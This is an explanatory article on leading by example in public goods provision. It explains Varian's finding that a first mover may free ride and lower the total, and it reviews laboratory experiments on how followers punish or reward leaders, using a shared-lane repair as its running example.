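# Sequential contributions and leadership by example in unequal groups

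## What does it mean to lead by contributing first?

In the economics of groups, leading by example means contributing to a public good before the other members do, and where they can see it. A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not that member contributed to it. The term has little to do with governments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out, since a private firm can supply a public good too. A contribution need not be money, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also covers restraint, as when many people each limit their pollution. In both cases a member who contributes nothing still gets the benefit, so everyone has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it.

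Suppose three households share a private lane, and the pipe that carries a stream under it is failing. If each household puts money in a sealed envelope and they open the envelopes together, economists call the contributions simultaneous, because each household chooses its amount without knowing what the others gave. If one household instead writes its amount on a sheet that the other two read before adding theirs, the contributions are sequential. The household that writes first is the leader, or first mover, and the other two are followers.

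Here, a "leader" is only someone who contributes first and in public. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, distinguished leadership from authority because following a leader is voluntary. The household at the top of the sheet cannot fine its neighbours or send them a bill. In many experiments, the leader has no reputation to draw on either. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled data from fourteen laboratory studies, including only studies with at least one version in which the leader was chosen at random. The question is whether going first in public makes the others give less, the same or more.

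### Rich, keen and informed members

Of the three households on the lane, one owns the large house and could easily pay for the whole repair. Another is a nurse on modest pay who drives over the pipe twice a day. The third is a retired engineer who has crawled underneath and knows whether the pipe will last the winter.

Each of the three has a different advantage. The owner of the large house has the biggest endowment, which is the money (or, in a laboratory, the tokens) a member can divide between private use and the public good. The nurse benefits most from the good, and the engineer knows most about what the repair is worth. Calling members "big" or "advantaged" easily confuses these advantages. A rich leader may benefit little from the repair if the large house stands empty ten months of the year, and a member can be wealthy or use the good daily without knowing much about drainage.

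Outside the laboratory, the same person often has several of these advantages, so it is hard to tell which of them followers are reacting to. Experimenters can vary them separately. Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, list one set of studies that vary endowments and another that vary what members get back from the public good. Their own experiment gives every member the same 20 tokens and varies only the benefit. They also distinguish differences in how much members give up by contributing, since an hour of work on the lane is a greater sacrifice for a busy person than for an idle one.

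### The linear game

Most laboratory work on leading by example uses what economists call the linear public goods game. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, set out its basic form. Each member divides a stock of tokens between a private account, which pays only that member, and a group account, which pays everybody. Write *e* for the endowment and *c* for the member's own contribution. The member then earns

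*e* − *c* + *q* × (sum of all contributions).

The number *q* is the marginal per capita return, which is what each member earns from one more token in the group account. Isaac and colleagues define it as a member's gain from moving one token into the group account, divided by what that token would have earned in the private account. Experimenters set *q* below 1, so that members get back less than they give up for each token they contribute, and above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of members, so that the group as a whole gains from each contribution.

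In several of the experiments in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, four members have 20 tokens each and the return is 0.4. If nobody gives, each member ends with 20. If everybody gives everything, the group account holds 80 tokens and each member earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a member who keeps her tokens while the other three give all of theirs earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Whatever the others do, each token a member moves to the group account loses her 0.6. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing their own choice alone, is therefore for everyone to give nothing.

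If one of the four goes first and gives all 20 tokens, a follower who expects nothing from the other two earns 28 by keeping everything and 16 by giving everything. If the leader gives nothing, the follower earns 20 by keeping everything and 8 by giving everything. Keeping everything earns the follower 12 more in both cases, so the leader's gift makes the follower better off without changing what a selfish follower should do. A selfish leader who works this out in advance also gives nothing. Economists call reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction". Its result is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the prediction for a sequential game in which every later mover is expected to respond in their own best interest.

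A leader who gives 20 tokens in this game is betting that others will follow. If nobody does, she ends with 8 tokens instead of the 20 she would have if nobody gave. To end with more than 20, she needs the three followers to contribute more than 30 tokens between them, half of what they hold. The selfish prediction is that they contribute nothing, so she would always lose by leading.

Even without a leader, people do not behave quite as the selfish prediction requires. Selfish players would contribute nothing whether the marginal per capita return, *q*, is 0.3 or 0.75, but Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found less free riding when the return was higher. They also found that larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew. Isaac and colleagues (1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, mostly playing for course credit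 rather than cash, and found that these groups provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Each person's return from a token seems to matter more than the size of the group.

The linear game can accommodate unequal members. In Yu and Kocher's version, two of the four members have a return of 0.4 and the other two a return of 0.8. Each token given now pays the group 2.4 in total, a net gain of 1.4 after subtracting the token's own value of 1. A low-benefit giver loses 0.6 per token and a high-benefit giver only 0.2, but because both lose, the selfish prediction is still that all four give zero. The inequality does change the idea of a fair share. If everybody gives 20 tokens, the low-benefit members earn 32 each and the high-benefit members 64. Equal gifts no longer produce equal earnings, so a follower who wants to be fair doesn't know which of the two the leader's example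 stands for.

### The concave game

On the lane, the first few hundred pounds stop the pipe from collapsing, while the last few pay for a neater verge. With many public goods, each extra unit contributed is worth less than the one before. A game with this feature is called concave, after the shape of the curve of benefit against total contributions, and it leads to a different prediction about followers.

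*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) gives a convenient example in which two players, High and Low, start with 17 tokens each. A token kept is worth 50 points to its owner. A token put in the shared account earns points for both players, but High earns more than Low, and each additional token brings both of them less. By the formula behind the experiment's payoffs (before rounding), the first shared token brings High about 88 points, the fifteenth about 51 and the sixteenth about 49, so High alone would give 15 tokens. Low gets about 60 points from the first token and less than 50 from each token after the sixth, so Low alone would give 6. These amounts are the players' standalone contributions, meaning what each would give if nobody else gave anything. They are a useful measure of how keen each player is to contribute, and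 the difference between them doesn't reflect wealth here because the endowments are equal.

Suppose Low leads and High follows. High's earnings from the shared account depend on the total in it, regardless of who contributed the tokens. If Low gives nothing, a selfish High gives 15. If Low gives 4, High gives 11, and if Low gives 6, High gives 9. The total is 15 every time, so Low's contribution only reduces the amount High gives. This is crowding out, a fall in one member's contribution caused by a rise in another's, and in this example it is one for one. With the roles reversed, crowding out stops at a smaller contribution from the leader. If High leads with 2 tokens, Low adds 4. Once High has given 6, Low adds nothing, and every further token from High raises the total.

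The exact one-for-one rate depends on the simplifying assumption that a kept token is always worth 50 points. If each extra token kept is worth less than the last, the leader's gift in effect makes a follower a little richer, and the follower will usually spend part of the saving on the public good. Followers then still cut their contributions, but by less than the leader gives. A leader who foresees this can exploit it by giving little, and Varian, in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, showed that the total may fall when the member who likes the good most goes first.

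The concave game also shows why a sequential game needs its own equilibrium concept. Suppose High, the follower, threatens to give nothing unless Low gives at least 6 tokens. If Low believes this, giving 6 is the best reply, because High then raises the total to 15 and Low earns about 1,260 points instead of 850. Neither player would gain by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if Low gives nothing, High earns 850 by carrying out the threat and 1,150 by giving 15 tokens, so a High who cares only about points gives the 15. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the threat and predicts that Low gives nothing and High provides all 15 tokens. This prediction depends heavily on followers being so forgiving, and real followers may not be.

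Wealth alone does not change the incentive to contribute in either game. If Low had 170 tokens instead of 17, she would still stop at six, because the seventh would still bring her less than the 50 points she gives up by contributing it. A member of the linear game with 200 tokens would still lose 0.6 on each one she contributes. If a leader's wealth affects what others give, the effect must come from something these two games leave out, such as the lower value a rich person puts on an extra pound, or what followers think a rich person ought to give.

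### Substitution, information and reciprocity

A leader's gift might change what followers do in three main ways. The first is substitution, in which followers treat the gift as part of the job already done and give less themselves, as High does above. The second is information, in which followers who do not know what the good is worth take the gift as evidence from someone who does. Hermalin's leader uses this to persuade people who have reason to suspect her of misleading them. The third is reciprocity. Followers who are conditional cooperators give more when others do, even at a cost to themselves, so they give more after a generous gift from the leader than after a mean one.

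Substitution lowers the followers' gifts. Reciprocity can raise or lower them, depending on the leader's example. Information can also do either, since followers would take a small gift from the retired engineer as a sign that the pipe is sound. Potters and colleagues (2005) describe the favourable case, in which uninformed donors copy the informed one. She expects this, so she contributes when doing so is efficient.

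The choice of game determines which of these an experiment can detect. In the linear game, a selfish follower gives nothing anyway, so has no contribution to cut. Everybody normally knows the value of *q*, so the leader has no private information about the good to reveal. The game is therefore a clean test for reciprocity, and the results are fairly encouraging. Across the eleven studies in which Eisenkopf and Kölpin could compare groups with and without a leader, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment, although some individual studies found no clear effect. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a separate meta-analysis, found that followers' average contribution was about 79% of the leader's.

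Those figures should not be applied directly to the lane, because they come from games designed to remove the selfish motive for giving less when others give more. That motive is present on the lane, because once the owner of the large house has paid for the pipe, her neighbours have less left to pay for. Gächter and colleagues chose the concave game because most earlier experiments had left this motive out. In their game, a follower who wants to return the leader's kindness also has a selfish reason to give less the more the leader has given, and her contribution reflects both motives.

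## Why can going first lower the total?

Varian's 1994 model includes only substitution, meaning that members give less when others give more, and leaves out reciprocity and information. In this model, a leader never raises the total above what the members would give if they all chose at once, and sometimes lowers it.

When the total falls, it is because the leader has used her first move to commit to a small gift. The followers must then pay for the good themselves or go without.

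### Two neighbours

Leave the retired engineer aside and suppose that only the nurse and the owner of the large house can pay for the pipe. Each member *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ and gives *g*ᵢ, and the total is *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂. Her utility, or how well off she is in money terms, is

*u*ᵢ(*G*) + *w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ.

The first term is what the repair is worth to her, and the rest is the money she keeps. As in High and Low's game, each extra pound spent on the repair is worth less to her than the one before, while the value of each pound she keeps stays at one pound.

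A member's standalone contribution, *S*ᵢ, is the amount at which one more pound spent on the repair is worth exactly a pound to her, or *u*ᵢ′(*G*) = 1. The nurse's is larger, so she is the keener of the two. Varian assumes that both members can afford their standalone contributions, so wealth plays no part for now.

Number the leader 1 and the follower 2. The follower reacts as High and Low did when they followed, by making up any shortfall from *S*₂. After a gift of *g*₁ from the leader she gives

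max(*S*₂ − *g*₁, 0).

If the two households instead contribute at the same time, in sealed envelopes, the only Nash equilibrium is for the nurse to give her full standalone contribution and the owner to give nothing. If the owner gave anything, the nurse's best reply would be to top up the total to her own standalone contribution. That is more than the owner would give alone, so the owner would wish she had kept her money. (If they were equally keen, they could split the amount in any way.) The simultaneous total is therefore the larger of the two standalone contributions.

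Now suppose one of them writes on the sheet first. Her first *S*₂ pounds don't raise the total, because each replaces a pound the follower would have given. If she gives less than *S*₂, her payoff, leaving out her wealth, is *u*₁(*S*₂) − *g*₁, which is highest when she gives nothing. If she gives more than *S*₂, the follower gives nothing and her payoff is *u*₁(*g*₁) − *g*₁. When she is the keener member, this is highest at her standalone contribution, *S*₁. She therefore chooses between free riding, worth *u*₁(*S*₂), and paying for everything, worth *u*₁(*S*₁) − *S*₁.

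If the owner goes first, she gives nothing, because the nurse will pay for a bigger repair than the owner would have bought. The total is therefore the same as with sealed envelopes.

If the nurse leads and gives nothing, the owner buys the smaller repair. To get the bigger one, she has to pay for all of it, because the owner then gives nothing. She would be willing to pay the difference between the two, but she can't do that when she moves first. She therefore free rides and the total falls, unless the improvement over the smaller repair is worth the full cost of the bigger one to her.

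### How different the two must be

To calculate how much keener the nurse must be before she pays, suppose each member values the repair at *u*ᵢ(*G*) = *a*ᵢ ln *G*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *a*ᵢ measures how much the member likes the good. One more pound is worth *a*ᵢ/*G*, which equals 1 when *G* = *a*ᵢ, so the member's standalone contribution is *a*ᵢ.

A keener leader gets *a*₁ ln *a*₂ by giving nothing and *a*₁ ln *a*₁ − *a*₁ by giving her standalone amount. Dividing both by *a*₁ shows that she prefers to give nothing when ln *a*₁ − ln *a*₂ is less than 1, or

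*a*₁ < *e* × *a*₂,

where *e* is about 2.72. She free rides unless her standalone contribution is more than 2.72 times the follower's.

Suppose the nurse's standalone contribution is 20 and the owner's is 10, in hundreds of pounds. If the nurse goes first and gives nothing, the owner gives 10 and the nurse gets 20 ln 10, or about 46.1. If she gives 20, she gets 20 ln 20 − 20, or about 39.9. She therefore gives nothing, and the total is 10 instead of the 20 raised with sealed envelopes. The change leaves the nurse better off by about 6 and the owner worse off by about 17.

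If the nurse's standalone contribution is 30, she gets about 69.1 by free riding and 72.0 by contributing, so she contributes. The owner gives nothing, and the total is 30 whoever goes first.

Giving simultaneously, in sealed envelopes, also raises too little. The total is best for the two households together when their values for another pound add up to a pound. For *a* = (20, 10), this is where 20/*G* + 10/*G* = 1, so the best total is 30. Simultaneous giving reaches only 20 because each household ignores what its money does for the other. Letting the keener household lead lowers the total further, from 20 to 10.

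The figure of 2.72 comes from the logarithm, and a different formula would give a different cut-off. Varian points out that, in general, a leader free rides if their tastes are close to the follower's, but may pay for everything if they like the good much more. He adds that if the two bid for the right to move first, the one who likes the good less would bid more.

The nurse's advantage depends heavily on her gift being final. After the owner has put in 10, the next pound of repair is worth £2 to the nurse, so she would like to add another 10 herself. If the owner expects her to do this, the owner gives nothing and the nurse is back to paying 20. A leader who wants to free ride therefore needs a reason why she can't add more later, such as a deadline or having already spent the money on something else. Her small gift is then already settled when the follower decides, whereas High's threat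 in the earlier game failed because she would not have wanted to carry it out.

Parents can be in the nurse's position when they decide how much to save for retirement, because they choose before their children do. If they spend everything, and their children will not let them starve, the children have to support them. The parents' best choice is then to spend rather than save, even though they care more about their own old age than their children do. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

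In this model, a larger gift from the leader never lowers the total, though it can raise the total by less than she gives. If the nurse gave 20 out of principle, the owner would give nothing and the total would be 20. Her first 10 would only replace what the owner would otherwise have given, so her gift of 20 would raise the total by 10.

### A leader who is unsure of the follower

So far the nurse has known exactly how much the owner would give. Varian also considered a leader who has to guess. Write *F*(*g*) for the probability that the follower's standalone contribution is below *g*. An extra pound from the leader raises the total only in that case, since a keener follower would have put the pound in anyway. If the leader gives anything, she therefore stops where

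*u*₁′(*g*)*F*(*g*) = 1.

If the follower might be the keener of the two, the leader gives less than she would if she were sure she was keener.

Suppose the nurse's standalone contribution is 30 and the owner's is 10, but there is a 5% chance that the owner secretly loves the lane and would give 40 alone. The condition becomes (30/*g*) × 0.95 = 1, so the nurse gives 28.5 instead of 30. If the chance is 10%, the condition gives 27, but she does slightly better by giving nothing. The total is then 10 instead of 30 nine times out of ten. Such a small doubt has a large effect because the example was deliberately set close to the free-riding cut-off.

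The follower responds only to the amount on the sheet, so what she knows about the leader's tastes makes no difference here. It would matter if she did not know what the repair was worth and thought the leader did.

### When the leader is richer

Wealth has had no effect so far because each pound a member kept was worth a pound to them, however rich they were. Varian's more general theorem drops that assumption and allows the two members to value the public good and their private spending in almost any way, provided that each would want more of both if they were richer.

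The leader's gift now in effect makes the follower a little richer, so each pound of it reduces her own gift by less than a pound. Let *f*₂(*w*) be the total she would choose if she had wealth *w* to divide by herself. Her response to a gift of *g*₁ is

max(*f*₂(*w*₂ + *g*₁) − *g*₁, 0).

The theorem is that the leader never gives more than she would in the simultaneous game, and the total is never higher. Suppose both members give in the simultaneous game. The leader's last pound is then worth exactly what it costs her, if the follower's gift stays the same. But if she goes first and each pound she gives makes the follower give 50p less, her last pound adds only 50p of repair, and she no longer thinks it worth giving. She cuts her gift, the follower replaces only part of the cut, and the total falls.

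In symbols, the effect on the leader's utility of giving one more pound, starting from the simultaneous outcome, is

(her marginal utility from *G*) × (the slope of the follower's response).

Her marginal utility is positive and the slope is negative, so she gains by giving less.

Suppose the owner has 14, the nurse has 10, and each member's utility is *x* × *G*, where *x* is the money she keeps and *G* is the total given. A member who sees the other give *g* maximizes her utility by giving half the difference between her own wealth and *g*.

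When both choose at once, the owner gives 6 and the nurse gives 2, for a total of 8. Each amount is the best response to the other, since (14 − 2)/2 = 6 and (10 − 6)/2 = 2.

If the nurse goes first and gives *g*, the owner's reply brings the total to (14 + *g*)/2. The nurse's utility is then (10 − *g*)(14 + *g*)/2, which falls with every pound she gives. So she gives nothing, the owner gives 7, and the total is 7.

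If the owner leads, her utility is (14 − *g*)(10 + *g*)/2, which is highest at *g* = 2. The nurse then gives 4, so the total is 6 and the richer household gives half as much as the poorer one. The owner's utility rises from 64 in the simultaneous game to 72, while the nurse's falls from 64 to 36. The nurse would also gain from leading, but only from 64 to 70, and the total would fall less.

Wealth matters in this example because an extra pound of private spending is worth less to a richer person. Each member would put half her wealth into the repair if she were alone, so the owner's standalone contribution is 7 and the nurse's is 5. The owner is the keener member because she is richer, although they have the same tastes.

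Varian showed that a small transfer of wealth between the households does not change the total while both are giving. If £1 moves from the owner to the nurse before the owner leads, the owner gives £1 less and the nurse gives £1 more. The total remains 6, and each household keeps as much for itself as before. Warr (1983) and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) had already found essentially the same result for simultaneous giving.

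Larger transfers do have an effect. In the table below, combined wealth is always 24 and utility is always *x* × *G*. Only the leader's share of the wealth changes.

| Leader's wealth | Follower's wealth | Leader gives | Follower gives | Total | Total if both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 14 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
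| 18 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

When the leader has between 12 and 16, transfers between the two players don't change the total, as Varian found. When she has less than 12, she has no gift left to cut, so moving money to the follower raises the total. Just below 17, she switches to paying for everything, because the follower is now too poor to be worth free riding on. The total then jumps to about 8.5, the same as in the simultaneous game.

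Leading therefore does the most harm in this example when the two are equally rich or the leader is moderately richer. It does no harm once she holds more than about 70% of the money. Another formula would move these boundaries, but a very rich leader is not necessarily worse for the group than one who is only slightly richer than the follower. When the gap is small, the follower can still afford much of the repair.

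### Committing to a price instead

An early commitment doesn't have to lower the total. In the cases above, the leader commits to an amount, but Varian also studied members who commit to sharing the cost of each other's gifts.

In this version, each household first offers a subsidy, which is the share it will pay of every pound the other household gives. Then both give at the same time. With the original utility, in which a kept pound is always worth a pound, both households want to offer a subsidy. A household that gives a pound directly is a pound poorer, but if it offers a 10% subsidy, a pound from its neighbour costs it only 10p. Wanting someone else to pay lowered the total before, but here it leads each household to encourage the other to give.

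In the earlier example, the nurse is at 20 and the owner at 10. In equilibrium, the nurse pays two thirds of every pound the owner gives, and the owner pays one third of every pound the nurse gives. So the nurse bears two thirds of the cost, whoever puts the money in. The total is 30, the best amount for the two together. Economists call this a Lindahl outcome, in which each person's share of the cost equals what the last pound is worth to her.

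The nurse ends with about 48.0, more than the 46.1 she got by going first and giving nothing. The owner ends with about 24.0, compared with 13.0 when the nurse led. But the owner had about 30.0 when both used sealed envelopes and the nurse paid for everything, so she would not vote for the subsidy scheme if that were the alternative.

With three or more households, each wants the others to be subsidized but would rather someone else paid. Varian designed more complicated schemes to deal with this.

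### What makes a leader give more

The general theorem depends on the follower giving less when the leader gives more. If the follower gave more instead, the leader's last pound would also bring in extra money from the follower. That pound would be worth more to her than it cost, so she would give more than in the simultaneous game. The follower would then give more too, and the total would rise. Conditional cooperators could have this effect even on a selfish leader, provided that they matched enough of what she gave.

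Romano and Yildirim (2001), in *Why charities announce donations*, started from the fact that charities often announce gifts as they come in, which turns giving into a sequential game. If donors care only about the total, a charity raises more by not announcing gifts, for the reasons Varian gave. Romano and Yildirim allowed donors to have other motives, such as "warm glow", the pleasure of having given something oneself, or the snob appeal of being a donor. With these motives, announcing gifts can raise the total.

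A response can also slope upward because of the work itself. Hattori and Yamada (2019), in *Effective Leadership Selection in Complementary Teams*, describe two people whose efforts make each other more productive, like neighbours lifting a heavy length of pipe. Their joint output is

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + α*g*₁*g*₂,

where α measures how much the efforts help each other. When α is zero, the efforts simply add up, as contributions do in Varian's model.

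In an example with α = 1, the two share the output equally, and an effort of *g* lowers a person's own payoff by *g*². If they choose at the same time, each puts in about 0.33 and they produce 0.78. If one goes first, the leader puts in 0.43, the follower puts in 0.36, and they produce 0.94. Both are better off than before, but the follower gains more because she puts in less effort. Each person would therefore rather go second, unlike in Varian's team, where each would rather go first.

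Hattori and Yamada conclude that the member of a pair who gives up more by putting in effort should lead. The other member responds more strongly to a good example, so she is more useful as the follower. This conclusion depends on each member's effort making the other's more effective, and we can infer little from it about members who put money into a common pot.

A minimum cost can also give the leader a reason to be generous. A group gets a threshold public good only if total contributions reach a set minimum. Suppose the pipe costs £900, half a pipe is useless, and a working one is worth £500 to each of the three households. No household would pay £900 for something worth £500 to it, so if each expects the others to give nothing, they all give nothing. If each is giving £300, none has a reason to change its contribution either. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the households may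 well end up without a pipe.

Now suppose the owner writes down £450 before the others choose. The remaining £450 is less than the pipe is worth to either follower, so each would rather pay all of it than lose the pipe, even if they expected nothing from the other. This rules out the outcome in which neither follower contributes. The owner also gains, because she pays £450 for a pipe worth £500 to her.

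In his 1998 theory of charitable fund-raising, James Andreoni applied this reasoning to "seed money", the large gift that a charity announces at the start of a campaign. He added fixed costs to the standard model and showed that a project might then raise nothing without such a gift. *Seeds to Succeed*, a laboratory test of his model, supported it for projects with high enough fixed costs.

Even a threshold doesn't guarantee that the leader will give generously. If the two followers write their contributions on the sheet one after the other, the owner can give nothing and the group will still get its pipe. The last household will pay up to £500 to get the pipe, so the middle household puts in just over £400 to bring the remaining cost within that limit.

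### Cutting emissions before a negotiation

The downward response is also a problem for a leader who does not want to free ride. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003) explains the reasoning in *Unilateral actions*. The country acts as if each unit of its own cut brought it some extra benefit, perhaps because its environmental groups have persuaded the government to set a good example. Other countries benefit from the cleaner air, so a further cut is worth less to them, and they cut less.

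*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004), an experiment built on Hoel's model, starts from his prediction for countries that choose their emissions at the same time, without a treaty. A cut by the leading country then lowers total emissions, but by less than the cut itself, because the other countries offset part of it. No country in this version of the model exploits the first move as Varian's leader does.

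An early cut is riskier when a treaty has yet to be negotiated. Hoel found that total emissions could then end up higher than if the country had waited. A much simpler example than his shows how this might happen. Suppose two countries can each make one cut, which costs the country making it 6 and benefits each country by 4. Neither would cut alone, because it would spend 6 to get 4. If they agree that both will cut, each spends 6 and gets 8, for a gain of 2.

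If one of the two countries makes its cut before the talks, it spends 6 and each country gains 4. The other country would then lose 2 by cutting too, and the leader has no cut left to offer in exchange, so there is one cut instead of two. The leader could still offer money, since a second cut is worth 4 to the leader and the other country needs only a little over 2 to agree. But the leader would then have paid for its own cut and part of the other country's.

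The early cut does harm if it ruins a treaty that would have produced two cuts, but if the countries were never going to agree, one cut is better than none. In this example, waiting gives more cuts on average only if the chance of a treaty is above one half. Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government for a unilateral cut.

Brandt thought this too pessimistic when countries are uncertain about costs. If cutting emissions costs similar amounts everywhere, and one country has privately discovered that its costs are low, a deep cut can reveal this to the others and give them a selfish reason to cut more. But Brandt also noticed that the country most likely to move first is the one that expects the strongest response from the others. That country is likely to have overestimated the response, just as the winner of an auction may have overestimated what the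 prize is worth.

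## Do first movers free ride as the theory predicts?

Two teams of economists have tested Varian's two-person game in a laboratory, paying people according to how they played. In both experiments, most first movers gave something, and those who gave nothing earned much less than the theory predicts.

### A nearly equal pair

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, studied 126 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin. The students played in pairs of one Red and one Blue player. Each could buy up to 20 units of a shared investment at 10 cents a unit, and both earned money from the total. Red's standalone contribution was 9 units and Blue's was 8, so Red had only a slightly stronger incentive to contribute. Each student played 14 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round.

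If both players are selfish and choose at the same time, Red should buy 9 units and Blue none. If Red chooses first, she should buy nothing and leave Blue to buy 8. Red then earns $1.14 and Blue 35 cents. The total falls by only one unit, but the whole cost moves from Red to Blue.

In the experiment, the two players shared the cost in both games. When they chose at the same time, Red bought 4.4 units on average and Blue bought 4.1. When Red chose first, she bought 3.1 and Blue bought 4.0. Even in the last five rounds, only 17% of pairs in the sequential game matched the theory's prediction exactly, compared with 1% in the simultaneous game.

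First movers did not become more generous with experience. Their average purchase fell from 4.1 units in the first five rounds to 2.8 in the last five, and they bought nothing in 31% of the later games, up from 23% of the earlier ones. Andreoni and colleagues nevertheless concluded that first movers tried to exploit their position early on, but that concern for fairness eventually prevailed. The totals in the two games did become more alike, because purchases fell more in the simultaneous game. Over all 14 rounds, pairs bought 8.55 units when they chose simultaneously and 7.15 when Red led, while in the last five rounds they bought 7.16 and 6.55.

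Andreoni and colleagues found no support for Varian's prediction. That conclusion is fair for the split of the cost, but the evidence on the total is less clear. The total fell by 1.4 units when Red led, more than the predicted one unit. Gächter and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, the lowest figure their test could give with only three sessions of each game. In the last five rounds, the difference could easily have been chance. Because the players were so similar, the experiment was always unlikely to settle whether the total falls.

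### Why followers refuse to pay

Andreoni and colleagues also ran a "best-shot" game, in which only the larger of the two purchases counts. Red still went first, and the theory again predicted that Red would buy nothing and Blue would buy 8.

This time the prediction did well. In the last five rounds, 61% of pairs matched it exactly. Leaders bought nothing in 30% of games in the first half of the experiment and 65% in the second half.

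The followers' behavior explains much of the difference. After Red bought nothing, Blue could buy 8 units, which gave Blue 35 cents and Red $1.14, or buy nothing, which gave them both zero. These payoffs were the same in both sequential games. Yet Blue bought nothing in response 31% of the time in the ordinary game and only 11% of the time in the best-shot game.

If followers had objected only to earning less than the leader, they would have refused equally often in both games. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that followers also considered what the leader could have done instead. In the ordinary game, Red could have bought 4 units and left Blue to buy the other 4. In the best-shot game, splitting the cost like this wastes money because the smaller purchase adds nothing, so Red had a better excuse for buying nothing.

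A few leaders in the best-shot game behaved differently. One alternated between buying 0 and 9 units so that the followers would not always have to pay. Two others bought 9 in most rounds because they wrongly believed that going first was the weaker position. One of them concluded this after a follower refused to pay in an early round. Since their followers then bought nothing, neither leader discovered the mistake.

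### A less equal pair

Gächter and colleagues made Varian's prediction more likely to hold by making the two players less alike. Their players were High and Low from the earlier example, with standalone contributions of 15 and 6 tokens. The total should therefore fall from 15 to 6 when High leads. A fair split is also harder to define, because roughly equal contributions leave High well ahead. If High contributes 8 tokens and Low contributes 7, High earns 1,500 points and Low earns 1,205.

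The experiment used 192 students at the University of Nottingham. They kept the same role for 15 rounds and played each round with a randomly chosen partner. At the end, they were paid for one randomly drawn round, earning £12.69 on average. The averages below, with predictions in brackets, are for the half who played with the returns just described.

| Who goes first | Total given | High gives | Low gives | High earns | Low earns |
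|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 14.3 (15) | 10.5 (15) | 3.8 (0) | 1,289 (1,150) | 1,311 (1,555) |
| Low | 13.3 (15) | 9.4 (15) | 4.0 (0) | 1,293 (1,150) | 1,269 (1,555) |
| High | 10.2 (6) | 7.7 (0) | 2.5 (6) | 1,203 (1,340) | 1,228 (890) |

The total fell when High led, as Varian predicted, but by about 4 tokens instead of 9. Four separate groups of eight students played each version. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because all four groups in which High led gave less than every group in the other two versions. The highest average among those four was 10.8 tokens per pair, and the lowest among the other eight was 11.7.

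The difference persisted as players gained experience, whereas in the earlier experiment it had largely disappeared. In the last five rounds, pairs gave 8.4 tokens when High led, compared with 12.6 when they chose simultaneously and 11.5 when Low led. The median total when High led was 6 in those rounds, the predicted amount.

The theory was much less accurate about who would contribute. It predicted that High would give nothing when she led and that Low would respond by giving 6 tokens. Instead, High gave about three quarters of the total, and Low gave only 2.5 tokens, less than Low gave in either of the other versions. The total fell because High gave less and Low did not make up the difference.

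Outright free riding was fairly rare. In the 240 games in which High led, she gave nothing in 31 and her full standalone contribution of 15 tokens in 35. Giving nothing became more common with practice, since 18 of the 31 zeros came in the last five rounds. When Low led, she gave nothing more often than High did, in 59 of 240 games.

In theory, High should have earned 190 points more by leading than by following or choosing at the same time as Low, but she earned about 90 points less. Low should have earned 665 points more by leading than by following, but the difference was only 41 points, which could be due to chance. In the last five rounds, Low earned clearly more as a leader than as a follower, by 117 points, but no more than when both players chose at the same time.

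### Punishing a low first gift

High gained so little from leading because followers often refused to make up for what she held back. Gächter and colleagues compared each follower's gift with the follower's best response, the gift that would earn the follower the most points given the leader's gift. They call a smaller gift a punishment, because it lowers both the follower's earnings and the leader's, and a larger gift a reward.

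When Low led, High gave her best response in only 25% of games, less in 49% and more in 26%. When High led, Low gave the best response in 60% of games, less in 9% and more in 31%. About two thirds of the punishments followed a first gift of 0, 1 or 2 tokens.

The follower loses fairly little by punishing the first mover. If Low moves first and gives nothing, and High then gives nothing too, High loses 300 points and Low loses 705.

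A first mover may gain little from free riding if the follower contributes less than the theory predicts. High earns 1,150 points if she contributes 15 tokens and Low adds nothing. She earns 1,340 if she contributes nothing and Low adds 6, so free riding should earn her an extra 190. But Gächter and colleagues estimated that Low would add only about 4 tokens, which would leave High with 1,190, only 40 more than if she contributed 15. A High who cared even slightly about fairness, or worried about meeting a follower who would add even less, might well prefer to contribute.

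Followers also responded less to generous gifts than the theory predicts. When High led, Low cut her gift by only about 0.4 tokens for each extra token High gave, rather than the predicted one token. When Low led, High gave nearly the same amount whatever Low gave. The wish to reciprocate, also seen in the linear game, seems to have offset much or all of the selfish reason to give less.

Some of the apparent punishments could have been mistakes. A follower whose best response is 15 tokens out of 17 can give up to 15 too few but only 2 too many, so careless choices would often look like punishment. But mistakes should become rarer with practice, and contributions below the best response became more common. In the last five rounds, High gave less than her best response in 63% of the games in which Low led. When High led, the share of Lows who did this rose to 20%.

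Rewards became rarer over the same period. When Low led, the share of followers who gave more than their best response was 26% over all rounds but 12% in the last five. When High led, it was 31% over all rounds and 20% in the last five. Some of these gifts were probably not meant as rewards, because many followed very small first gifts. Andreoni and colleagues also found little sign of rewards. When a leader in their ordinary game bought 8 or more units, the follower bought 1.5 on average and most often bought none.

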